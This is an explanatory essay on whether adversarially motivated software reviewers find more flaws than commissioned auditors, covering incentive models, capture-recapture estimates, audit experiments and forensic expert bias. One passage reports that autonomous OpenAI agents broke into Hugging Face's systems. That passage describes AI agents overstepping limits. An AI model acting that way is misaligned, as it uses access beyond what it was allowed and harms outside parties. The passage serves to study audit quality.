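# Do adversarially motivated reviewers find more flaws than commissioned auditors?

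## What would count as finding more flaws?

An adversarial reviewer gains if a software system turns out to be faulty. Examples are an expert working for a defendant incriminated by a machine's reading and a hacker who is paid for each security hole found. A commissioned auditor assesses the system for its maker, owner or user. Courts, software companies and AI developers use both kinds of reviewer, and anyone who buys or relies on a review has reason to care which kind finds more real defects.

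The question is hard to answer because adversarially motivated reviewers and commissioned auditors seldom examine the same system under the same conditions. A hacker may probe a website from outside for as long as they stay interested, while a consultant gets the source code and two weeks. Occasionally the conditions are more similar. In New Jersey, the maker of a breath-testing device and a group of accused drivers each chose a software firm to read the same code. The two firms' reports reached different conclusions, as Hoens (2008) recorded for the state's supreme court in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*. Even there, a difference in motive is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

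### Who pays, what earns the reward, who publishes

Reviewers are often independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask who pays them, what their reward depends on, and who controls publication of the results. The table shows typical arrangements for five kinds of reviewer. The last is a red team, a group whose job is to attack a system to expose its weaknesses.

| Reviewer | Who pays | What the reward depends on | Who controls publication |
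|---|---|---|---|
| Defense expert | The defendant, or public defense funds | Usually hours worked; later engagements depend on being useful to defendants | Defense lawyers decide whether to use the report; a court may seal it |
| Bounty hunter | The maker or owner | Each flaw that the payer accepts as valid | Usually the payer, through the terms of the program |
| Maker's consultant | The maker | An agreed fee; repeat business depends on a satisfied client | The maker |
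| Government-appointed team | A public body | Salary or a fixed fee, whatever the team finds | The public body, within the limits of trade secrecy |
| In-house red team | The maker, as employer | Salary, and standing inside the company | The maker |

The maker pays bounty hunters, as it pays ordinary auditors, but only for valid flaws, so they belong with the adversarial reviewers. Members of an in-house red team have orders to attack but draw the same salary if every attack fails, so they are commissioned auditors with adversarial instructions. The defense expert's incentive is also weaker than it looks, because an hourly fee does not rise with the number of flaws, though an expert who never finds any will probably not be hired often. The government team's incentive depends a lot on whether the government itself uses the system, since a state that has convicted people on a machine's readings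 has something to lose from a bad report.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades control over the auditor in four steps. From lowest to highest, they are self-review, review by a second team in the same reporting line, review by a separate organization that the audited party pays, and review by a body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. The paper puts most outside audits of algorithms on the third step. The scale is useful, but it would put both a bounty hunter and a maker's consultant on that step, although only the consultant gets paid for a clean result.

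A fixed fee also gives auditors a reason to please the client if the client chooses who earns the next one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. It also urges work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

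### Three ways to examine a system

In a source-code review, someone reads the human-readable program, by hand or with tools, to look for defects. A reader can notice a formula that the manual never mentions, or a branch of the program that runs only in rare circumstances. *What is Security Source Code Review?*, a guide from the software security foundation OWASP, recommends code review for problems of privacy, information leakage and denial of service, and penetration testing (attacking a running system to find a way in) for certain more technical bugs. Code review is limited by human attention. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections of code and design documents caught 57% of the defects on average. The problem is worse for large programs, which nobody can read in full. A reviewer also cannot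 tell from the code alone whether a sensor is accurate, or whether the device in the police station runs the version that was reviewed.

Static analysis is automated checking of code without running it. The tool turns the code into a tree of its grammatical parts and compares the tree with rules describing patterns that may indicate flaws. It can check millions of lines every night. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools* credits such tools with finding buffer overflows (a program writing data past the space reserved for it) and SQL injection (an outsider inserting database commands through an input field). Authentication and access control problems are much harder to detect automatically. Unlike a missing bounds check, whether a receptionist should be able to open a patient's file can't be determined from the code. No tool can be right about every program, so in practice tools miss some flaws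 and flag some harmless code.

Black-box testing means judging a system only by feeding it inputs and checking its outputs. The tester examines the system as it runs, including its hardware and settings, without needing the maker's secrets, and a failure is hard to dispute when anyone can repeat the input. But the tester learns only about the inputs tried. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 ordinary uses, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. The tester also needs to know the right answer. That is easy when testing a breath-testing machine, because the tester can use vapor with a known alcohol content, but much harder when testing software designed to work out something nobody knows.

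The choice of method can strongly affect which flaws reviewers find. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) tried four techniques on OpenMRS, a medical records system of nearly four million lines. Static-analysis tools found 823 vulnerabilities. Sixty-two students, each exploring the running system by hand for three hours without the source code, found 185. Only one vulnerability was on both lists, even though nobody in the study stood to gain from embarrassing or protecting OpenMRS.

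### Findings, defects and consequential defects

A finding is anything a reviewer reports as a flaw, real or not. It becomes a confirmed defect when an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a finding is real and how serious it is, agrees. A confirmed defect is consequential if it can change a result someone relies on, such as a blood-alcohol figure or a DNA match. Many confirmed defects are not consequential, because a badly written routine can still return the right number.

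The number of alerts can be much larger than the number of flaws behind them. In the OpenMRS study, automated black-box tools raised 787 correct alerts but found only 23 separate vulnerabilities, because a single weakness can set off dozens of alerts. The count of more severe vulnerabilities matters more than the total, and it reversed the ranking of the two longest lists. Static tools found 823 vulnerabilities, more than four times the students' 185, but Elder and colleagues classed only 142 of the tools' vulnerabilities as more severe, against 165 of the students'.

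Severity is a judgment, too. The static tools had rated one group of 233 vulnerabilities as high or worse, and the researchers marked them down. They also marked down error messages that exposed source code, after the OpenMRS team pointed out that its source code was already public. That seems right, but it gave the system's owner a say in how serious the flaws were, and in a lawsuit or a bounty program a great deal of money can depend on the severity rating.

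Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that prove real:

precision = real findings ÷ all findings

A reviewer who reports 50 flaws, of which 20 hold up, has a precision of 0.4. Among the tools that Elder and colleagues ran, precision ranged from 0.09 for one black-box scanner to at least 0.94 for the static tools. One ill-fitting rule caused most of the scanner's false alarms, and without that rule's alerts its precision was 0.69. Somebody has to check each false alarm, and an adjudicator who has rejected forty bad findings may not look closely at the next one. But a reviewer can get high precision by reporting only the flaws they are sure of, and one who reports a single real flaw has a precision of 1.

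### Estimating what both reviewers missed

A reviewer's thoroughness is the share of all real flaws that the reviewer found, but nobody knows the total. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If most are, the population is probably not much larger than the number already caught. Software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, and treat each reviewer as one round of trapping.

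Suppose reviewer A finds 12 real flaws, reviewer B finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Then 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 flaws are known. B's ten serve as a sample of everything there is to find, and A had caught 4 of those ten, or 40%. If A caught 40% of all the flaws, and that came to 12, the total is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30. In general:

estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ shared flaws = 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

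| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A found** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **A missed** | 6 | 12 (estimated) | 18 |
| **Total** | 10 | 20 | 30 |

On this estimate, A found 40% of the flaws, B found a third, and 12 are still in the program. With numbers this small, the formula can be biased. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 13 × 11 ÷ 5 − 1 = 27.6. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated pairs of inspectors reading a document with 30 defects, and of the six estimators they tried, Chapman's was the best guide to whether the document needed another inspection. But on data from actual inspections, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and warned that the estimates could be well below the true number.

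The simple formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, and that A's finding a flaw does not change B's chance of finding it. It also assumes that both reviewers had the same version of the program, and that an adjudicator removed the false alarms and matched up the duplicates. Two reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm, so any left in the lists push the estimate up.

Some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 10 glaring flaws, which each reviewer spots with probability 0.8, and 40 subtle ones, which each spots with probability 0.1. Each reviewer will find about 12 flaws, and they will have about 7 in common, nearly all of them glaring. The formula will then give a total of about 21, when there are actually 50. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a classic experiment with a similar result, in which 27 independently written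 versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict. Later theorists explained this by supposing that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Opposed reviewers cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, because they tend to look in different places. A defense expert searches the code that turns a sensor's signal into a number for anything that could push the number up, while the maker's consultant may be checking the program line by line against a coding standard. Their lists will barely overlap, however many flaws there are. If A and B had shared one flaw instead of four, the estimate would have been 120; with none in common, the formula divides by zero. For the two OpenMRS lists, which shared one flaw, the formula gives an implausible 823 × 185 ÷ 1 = 152,255 vulnerabilities, or one for every 26 lines of the program.

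Two lists alone are not enough to tell which error has occurred. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review from a field that estimates unrecorded cases this way, notes that checking whether two sources depend on each other always requires at least one more source.

 

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* calls for at least three sources when estimating from hospital and death records, and the same minimum applies to software reviewers. *Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) examined a technique that has reviewers read as a user, a designer or a tester, on the assumption that each viewpoint catches different defects. Someone who wants flaws fixed should welcome this split, even though it makes the estimate of total flaws unreliable.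 When the reviewers are opposed, the 18 known flaws are well established, but the estimated total of 30 is close to a guess. A fairer comparison covers only the parts of the system that both reviewers examined, and has one adjudicator rule on both lists without knowing who reported what.

### What else could explain a difference

If the adversarial reviewer still finds more consequential defects, the reason might be either motive or access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to audit other models and varied what these auditors could see. Seeing inside the model was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The amount of data and computing power mattered more for measuring a gap in how a model treats two groups. The value of greater access therefore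 depends on the kind of flaw.

Hours and skill are just as easy to overlook. The OpenMRS students worked about 186 hours in total. In an earlier study that Elder and colleagues set out to replicate, six people spent a combined 30 hours exploring a different medical records system and found 8 vulnerabilities. Most of the students had little security experience, so a large group of near-beginners, like the large group a bounty program draws on, can produce a longer list than a small team.

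Scope includes what reviewers are told to look for, which can greatly affect what they find. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code containing two vulnerabilities. Without special instructions, 3% found the first and 21% found the second. Among those told to focus on security, some of whom also had a checklist, about 46% found the first and about 62% found the second. Outside the laboratory, a reviewer's instructions and motive are usually linked. A defense lawyer asks what is wrong with the machine, while its maker asks whether it meets the standard. An auditor on a flat fee might do as well as any adversary if the client also asked what is wrong with the machine.

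Sometimes the audited company sets nearly all of these conditions. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public. If a review like this finds few flaws, the result is weak evidence about the effect of the reviewers' motives and not much stronger evidence about whether the system is sound.

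The selection of cases also makes adversarial reviewers look better in the public record than they are, though nobody knows by how much. Defendants pay for a code review when they have some reason to suspect the machine and enough at stake to justify the cost. Reporters write up the reviews that found something alarming. A defense expert who finds nothing may never file a report, and when a commissioned auditor finds something serious, the maker may fix it quietly under a confidentiality agreement.

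## Why might a reviewer's incentives change what is found?

A defense expert and a consultant hired by the software's maker may report different flaws even if they have the same code, skill and instructions. Each has to decide how hard to look and which suspicions to report, and both decisions depend on what the reviewer stands to gain. Economists have studied these decisions mostly with courts in mind. They work out what a self-interested person would do under stated assumptions, and experimenters have since tested some of the predictions.

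### How long to keep looking

Suppose a program has N flaws, and a reviewer finds each one at a rate of λ per hour. After t hours the reviewer has found N(1 − e^(−λt)) flaws on average. New ones turn up at a rate of Nλe^(−λt) per hour, which falls as fewer remain. If a flaw is worth v to the reviewer and an hour of work costs c, the reviewer should carry on until the next hour's expected gain is no more than its cost:

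v × Nλe^(−λt) = c, so t = (1/λ) ln(Nλv/c)

Take 10 flaws, λ = 0.005 and c = $200. The first hour yields 0.05 flaws on average, so a reward below $4,000 per flaw isn't worth an hour's work. Above that, the results look like this:

| Reward per flaw | Hours before stopping | Flaws expected | Cost of the reviewer's time | Total rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 45 | 2.0 | $8,900 | $10,000 |
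| $10,000 | 183 | 6.0 | $36,700 | $60,000 |
| $50,000 | 505 | 9.2 | $101,000 | $460,000 |
| $500,000 | 966 | 9.9 | $193,000 | $4,960,000 |

Doubling the reward from $5,000 to $10,000 triples the number of flaws found. Raising it tenfold from $50,000 adds less than one.

An auditor who contracts to work 505 diligent hours also finds 9.2 flaws, because the number found depends on the hours worked, not the reviewer's motive. At $200 an hour, the auditor costs $101,000, less than a quarter of what the bounty hunter collects for the same number of flaws. A buyer who could observe effort would therefore have no reason to pay extra for the bounty hunter's motive.

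A client can check the hours on a timesheet but not whether the auditor was diligent during them, and an auditor on a flat fee earns the same either way. If only a third of the 505 hours are real work, the auditor finds 5.7 flaws. Stephenson (2011), writing in the *Harvard Law Review* about how public bodies gather information, concluded that an overseer who can see how much research an agent does, and can commit in advance to rules based on it, can do a lot to get the right amount of research. Motive should therefore matter most where effort is hardest to observe. Reading unfamiliar code is close to the hardest kind of work to observe, although a client can learn more about the auditor's effort by asking for detailed records or by planting a few known flaws to see whether the auditor reports them.

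The model also shows a difference between two kinds of adversarial reviewer. A bounty hunter earns something for every flaw, but a defendant may need only one consequential defect to get a reading thrown out. If the first such flaw is worth $50,000 and the rest nothing, a reviewer facing the same 10 flaws will find one after about 20 hours on average and then stop, so an adversary with a lot at stake can find fewer flaws than a hired auditor.

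Real reviewers don't know N or λ. After finding the obvious flaws, a reviewer may find nothing for a while and wrongly conclude that the program has no flaws left. A large reward does not prevent this mistake, but a contract for a fixed number of hours might.

### Two advocates or one neutral reviewer

So far the reviewer has looked only for flaws, but the person deciding often also wants to know what can be said for the system. The best-known argument for using partisans in that case comes from Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999). Beniers, Dur and Swank's *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) restates the model compactly. A decision maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. There may be a good reason for A and, independently, a good reason for B. If both reasons exist, or neither does, the status quo is best. For a breath-testing machine, A might mean rejecting its readings, B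 accepting them without question, and the status quo accepting them only alongside other evidence.

Investigating either cause takes an amount of effort K and turns up proof with probability x. The decision maker sees the evidence but not the effort. Nobody could enforce a contract that depended on the evidence, so pay can depend only on the decision. Investigators cannot forge or hide evidence, they care only about pay and effort, and their pay cannot be negative.

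Suppose one neutral reviewer can investigate both A and B, each investigation takes $10,000 of effort (K), and each has a 30% chance (x) of finding proof. The reviewer gets a bonus whenever the decision moves away from the status quo, since a bonus for keeping it would reward doing nothing. Investigating A alone gives the reviewer a 30% chance of the bonus. Investigating B as well raises the chance only to 42%, because proof on both sides cancels out and the decision maker keeps the status quo. The second investigation therefore adds 12 percentage points for another $10,000 of effort, so the bonus must be at least $10,000 ÷ 0.12 = $83,333 to make it worthwhile. With that bonus, the reviewer collects an average of $35,000 for $20,000 of work.

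Suppose the decision maker now hires two reviewers and pays each one only if their own cause wins. Each wins when they have proof and the opponent has none, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. A bonus of 10,000 ÷ 0.21 = $47,619 just covers each reviewer's effort, so the decision maker gets both investigations for an expected $20,000. The advantage over hiring a single reviewer grows with x, the chance that an investigation finds proof. Once x reaches one half, no bonus will persuade a single reviewer to do both investigations, because the second is at least as likely to lose them the bonus as to earn it.

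This argument supports using a pair of opposed reviewers. It doesn't show that one adversary does better than one auditor, because a lone advocate investigates only one side. It also assumes that pay depends on the decision. A bounty program pays for evidence, so a reviewer who could collect for each piece on either side wouldn't lose pay when the pieces cancel out. Even so, *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts based on the information provided and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. That seems plausible, since someone who already wants a particular outcome needs less pay to work for it.

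If the defense expert proves a fault in the first week, the maker's expert can no longer win outright and may stop looking for evidence that would offset it. Beniers and colleagues show that to keep both experts searching, the decision maker must also pay them when the status quo survives, which means they are sometimes paid for finding nothing. Having the reviewers work in sequence reduces this problem, because the second reviewer's pay can depend on what the first one found, but it leads to a slower decision or less searching.

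### Which suspicions to report

A search usually ends with a list of suspicions, few of them certain. Say the reviewer thinks a suspicion has probability q of proving real, gains R if the adjudicator confirms it and loses P if the adjudicator rejects it. Reporting is worthwhile when

q × R > (1 − q) × P, or equivalently q > P ÷ (R + P)

A reviewer might have 100 suspicions, of which 10 have a 90% chance of being real, 20 have a 40% chance and 70 have a 10% chance. The penalty for false reports determines how many the reviewer submits to the adjudicator.

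| Penalty for a false alarm | Reports if q is above | Findings | Real flaws expected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 24 | 0.24 |
| A quarter of the reward | 0.2 | 30 | 17 | 0.57 |
| Equal to the reward | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |

An adversary who faces no penalty for false alarms will report nearly every possible flaw, limited only by the time it takes to write each one up. This list has the most real flaws, 24, along with 76 false alarms. A stiff penalty removes almost all the false alarms but also 15 of the real flaws. Which list is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with the value of an hour of the adjudicator's time.

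R measures how much better off a reviewer is for reporting a real flaw than for staying silent, so it may be negative when the vendor pays the reviewer. A consultant who hopes for more work from the same client might expect a confirmed flaw to cost $20,000 in lost business. The consultant then has no financial reason to report a suspected flaw at any value of q, even if it is certain to be real. The consultant can avoid reporting it without lying, simply by deciding that an odd result isn't worth another afternoon of work.

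The risk of exposure can change the sign of R. If the hidden flaw has a 10% chance of coming out later and costing the consultant $300,000 in lawsuits and lost reputation, silence has an expected cost of $30,000, and R becomes $10,000. The prospect of a later adversarial review could therefore make a commissioned auditor more candid, even if the adversary never finds anything new. Counting the flaws each reviewer found would not measure this effect.

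### When competition brings out the truth

A reader who knows what a reviewer wants can sometimes learn from what the report leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who try to influence a decision maker with verifiable information, which they can withhold but not invent. Suppose everyone knows that a manufacturer has a reliability score for its device, from 1 to 10. A manufacturer with a 10 will publish it. Readers will then assume that a silent manufacturer has at most a 9, so one with a 9 will publish too, and so on down the scale. If readers are this shrewd and well informed, competition between interested parties may not be needed to bring out the facts.

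Many readers take reports at face value. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not enough in general to inform such readers fully, but it is enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed and both know all the facts. Any fact that hurts one side then helps the other, so one of them always has a reason to report it.

Software disputes seldom fit these assumptions. Defendants who have never seen the source code can't point to helpful evidence in it. And a silent maker may have nothing to hide. Suppose 30% of devices have a serious flaw, half of all makers commission a review that would reveal it, and makers publish only clean results. The silent makers then include everyone with a flawed device (30% of all makers) and those with sound devices who never commissioned a review (35%). A silent maker's device therefore has a 46% chance of being flawed,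 which is suspicious but far from conclusive. If the law required every maker to commission a review, and everyone knew it, people could infer from a maker's silence that its device was flawed.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage comes from assigning the burden of proof to the right party.

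Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound. The maker has proof of the truth 80% of the time and the defense 40% of the time, and each shows only proof that helps its own side. Both stay silent if the machine is faulty and the defense has no proof (0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases), or if it is sound and the maker has no proof (0.5 × 0.2 = 10%). When neither side shows proof, the odds are therefore three to one that the machine is faulty. An arbitrator who rules against the maker whenever both are silent will be wrong in 10% of all cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, the average for the two parties, has to guess in the other 40% of cases and gets half of those wrong, or 20% of all cases.

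In this example, the whole gain comes from one side knowing more than the other. If each party had proof 60% of the time, the arbitrator would learn nothing from both staying silent and would again be wrong 20% of the time. In a 1996 working paper, Shin traced the advantage to increasing returns, because each improvement in an interested party's information is more valuable than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

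The maker of a machine nearly always knows more about it than the people it incriminates, so Shin's argument seems to favor requiring the maker to prove that the software works. But proving that software works is much harder than proving that it has a fault, because a test covers only the input tried. If even an honest maker whose software works would often lack proof, a maker's failure to provide it is weaker evidence of a fault than in the example.

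### Objections and replies

Two opposed reviewers must each learn the same program, and each has a reason to spend money on winning even if the extra work doesn't help anyone reach the truth. *Rent seeking through litigation* (2002) models a lawsuit this way, with each litigant choosing the level of effort that brings the best return. It weighs the benefit of correct judgments against the private and administrative costs.

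Stephenson describes the usual reply, that overlap insures against one reviewer's failure. In the stopping model, a second reviewer who independently repeats a 505-hour review finds about 0.7 more flaws for $101,000, while one who repeats a 45-hour review finds 1.6 more for $8,900. Duplication is cheap when the first search was shallow, but a buyer who can't observe effort often won't know whether it was. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure always has the lower social cost for a given level of justice.

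Adding a second expert may lead the first to do less research. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows that a decision maker may do better with a single biased expert, even when another with the opposite bias is available, because one expert's research can substitute for the other's.

An adversary also has no reason to report evidence that the system works. Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, measured the resulting loss in a model where each of two searches uncovers the truth with probability μ. An honest investigator who makes both searches finds nothing only if both fail, which has probability (1 − μ)². If two partisans make one search each, the side that the truth would hurt hides whatever it finds, so the judge learns nothing whenever the other side's search fails, which has probability 1 − μ. With μ = 0.6, the chance that the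 judge learns nothing is 16% with the investigator and 40% with the partisans.

The comparison assumes equal effort, which Dewatripont and Tirole dispute. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, modeled advocates and judges who must both work for their information, and found that advocates exert more effort. But to match the honest investigator in the example, each partisan would have to work hard enough to raise their chance of success from 60% to 84%. Iossa and Palumbo give a different reason to involve the parties, which is to keep watch on the judge. Each party knows that the other had a motive to hide evidence, so each has more reason to appeal against a bad decision and look for what was missing. This is valuable when a judge has wide discretion and might abuse it.

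Penalties for hiding evidence also help, and they affect how useful an opponent is. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) analyzed parties who each hold a different piece of evidence. When concealment is penalized, a party hides its evidence only if silence leaves the decision maker with a more favorable view than the evidence warrants. The party expects an opponent's evidence to correct that view on average, which makes hiding less attractive, so adding an opponent brings out more evidence. The effect reverses when disclosure is costly, because lawyers must prepare documents or trade secrets might leak. A party then stays silent even though this leaves the decision maker with a less favorable view than its evidence warrants. It expects the opponent's evidence to improve that view, so disclosure seems less worthwhile. Adding an opposed party can therefore leave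 the decision maker worse off. Kartik and colleagues present this as a qualification of arguments like Shin's, and it seems to apply to source code, which is expensive to disclose. A court that wants to benefit from opposition should penalize concealment and reduce the costs of disclosure, for instance through protective orders.

Unequal resources are a harder problem. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modeled an adversarial court as comparing the most favorable evidence from each side, and an idealized inquisitor as averaging all the evidence. They found that neither is always better. Comparing extremes can work when the two sides search equally hard. Suppose tests of a machine give scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a true average of 50. If each side runs nine tests and shows only the score that favors it most, the court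 will see about 90 and 10, and the midpoint will be correct. If the defendant can afford only one test, the court will see about 90 and 50, and the midpoint will be 70, which is too high.

Demougin and Deffains similarly argue that although the adversarial procedure costs less, it limits each investigation to what the party can afford, while an inquisitorial state controls the whole budget. Public funding for defense experts can reduce the imbalance. Defendants can also commission one review as a group, as New Jersey's drivers did, but neither option gives them the maker's years of familiarity with the code.

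Everything above also depends on an adjudicator who can tell a real flaw from a false one. Stephenson shows what happens without one, using the example of a scientist who favors regulation and reports to a skeptical policymaker. The policymaker can't check the science, so they discount whatever the scientist reports. The scientist expects this and has little reason to do the research. By the same logic, an adversarial reviewer facing a judge who can't read code could lose the motive to search that made them useful. A reviewer whose aims are closer to the judge's would do better.

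Letting the two sides attack each other's reports only partly solves the problem. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, extended a model like Shin's so that each side can try to show that the other has withheld evidence. Cross-examination sometimes makes an honest witness look dishonest. Unless the witness's own lawyer has a chance to repair the damage, it doesn't reduce errors for a given body of evidence, and it discourages both sides from gathering evidence. Giving the lawyer that chance reduces errors for a given body of evidence, but some of the discouragement remains.

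A judge can also appoint an expert. Kim (2017), in *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, found that judges decide more accurately with their own expert than with the same amount of advice from a litigant's expert, but that litigants will sometimes pay for an expert when a judge would find one too expensive. Disputes about software are easier for a judge to assess than many other expert disputes, because a judge who can't read code can still watch someone run an input that makes the machine print a wrong number.

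## What do experiments on paid and partisan reviewers show?

Experiments can test whether real reviewers behave as the economists' models predict. If an experimenter assigns incentives at random, any systematic difference between the groups' reports probably comes from the incentives rather than from the kind of person who chose the work. Most of the useful experiments concern factory pollution, psychological assessments and mock trials, so they apply to software only by analogy.

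### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

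Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

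Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as meeting the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

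Many auditors probably never took the readings at all. Plants under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. The old system therefore failed to get auditors to look for problems, as well as to report the ones they found.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Under the old rules, 44% of the back-checks but only 16% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, so auditors reported roughly 35 violations for every 100 they should have. Under the new rules, the estimates imply rates of 39% and 33%, or about 86 reported violations for every 100. These are net figures, because a few of the reported violations may have been false alarms. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations,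 and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

Differences in auditors' skill can't explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The comparison also rules out the explanation that higher pay let firms do better work, since they could have spent the extra money on all their audits.

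It is much less clear which of the four changes mattered, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues found that when the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, interrupting a steady decline. The bonuses probably had an effect of their own, but they started everywhere at once, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a client's readings checked became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realized that someone might check those too.

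The trial doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central fund. The researchers argue that each part would be weak alone. An auditor who needs to be rehired will still value a reputation for leniency, even with occasional back-checks, and a flat fee from a central fund does little good if the plant can still shop for an auditor or pay one on the side. The argument is convincing, and it implies that someone who copies only the central fund shouldn't expect the same results.

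The trial shows that a regulator can get commissioned auditors to report most of what they had been missing without making them adversaries. Auditors earned the bonus for agreeing with the back-check, whether the plant was clean or dirty. This scheme would be harder to copy for software. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but no instrument counts the flaws in a program, and a second reader may miss the same ones as the first.

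### Telling experts which side hired them

Experts tend to reach conclusions that favor the side that hired them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance. It seems to be common in American hearings on whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences end. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, describe cases in which the state's experts reported much higher psychopathy scores than the defense's experts. But lawyers may choose experts who already favor their side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that patterns in real cases can't show why experts are partial.

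To separate the two explanations, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and their colleagues hired experts for a sham legal case. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how they offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard instruments for assessing offenders. Three weeks later, 108 of them returned to score case files, at $100 per file, for what they thought was a large legal case. A retired lawyer met them for about 15 minutes and claimed to represent the prosecution or the defense. Everyone then scored the same files, and only four people guessed that the case was a sham. The researchers assigned each expert to a side at random, so lawyers' choices could not account for any difference between the sides (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014, *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*).

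On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has a 40-point scale, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defense's experts. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. The gap was smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which leaves less to the evaluator's judgment.

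Allegiance explains only part of the 29%. If the gaps between opposing experts follow a bell curve centered on three points, their standard deviation must be about 5.4 points for 29% of them to exceed six. With the same spread but no average gap, about 13% of pairs would still differ by more than six points in that direction. The experts evidently disagreed far more than the 3% benchmark implies, whichever side they were on. Murrie and Boccaccini also treat differences between individual evaluators as a separate source of unreliability.

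The experts were paid the same whatever score they gave, although some may have hoped for more work. A short conversation with a lawyer was apparently enough to shift their judgment, so paying a defense expert or a software maker's consultant by the hour won't make them neutral. The experiment can't show which side's experts scored more accurately, or whether both groups' scores had shifted, because no group worked for a neutral party.

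The experts in the study didn't think they were biased. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, public-sector evaluators suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Pacific Standard also reports that the experts' experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders did not predict the scores they gave, so it is hard to avoid allegiance by hiring a different kind of expert.

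Later experiments have had mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews two sets of studies on witness credibility that used the same materials, including letters from the hiring side. Only one set found allegiance to that side. Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess credibility. Each read the same ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse, supposedly on behalf of the defense, the court or a lawyer for the alleged victim.

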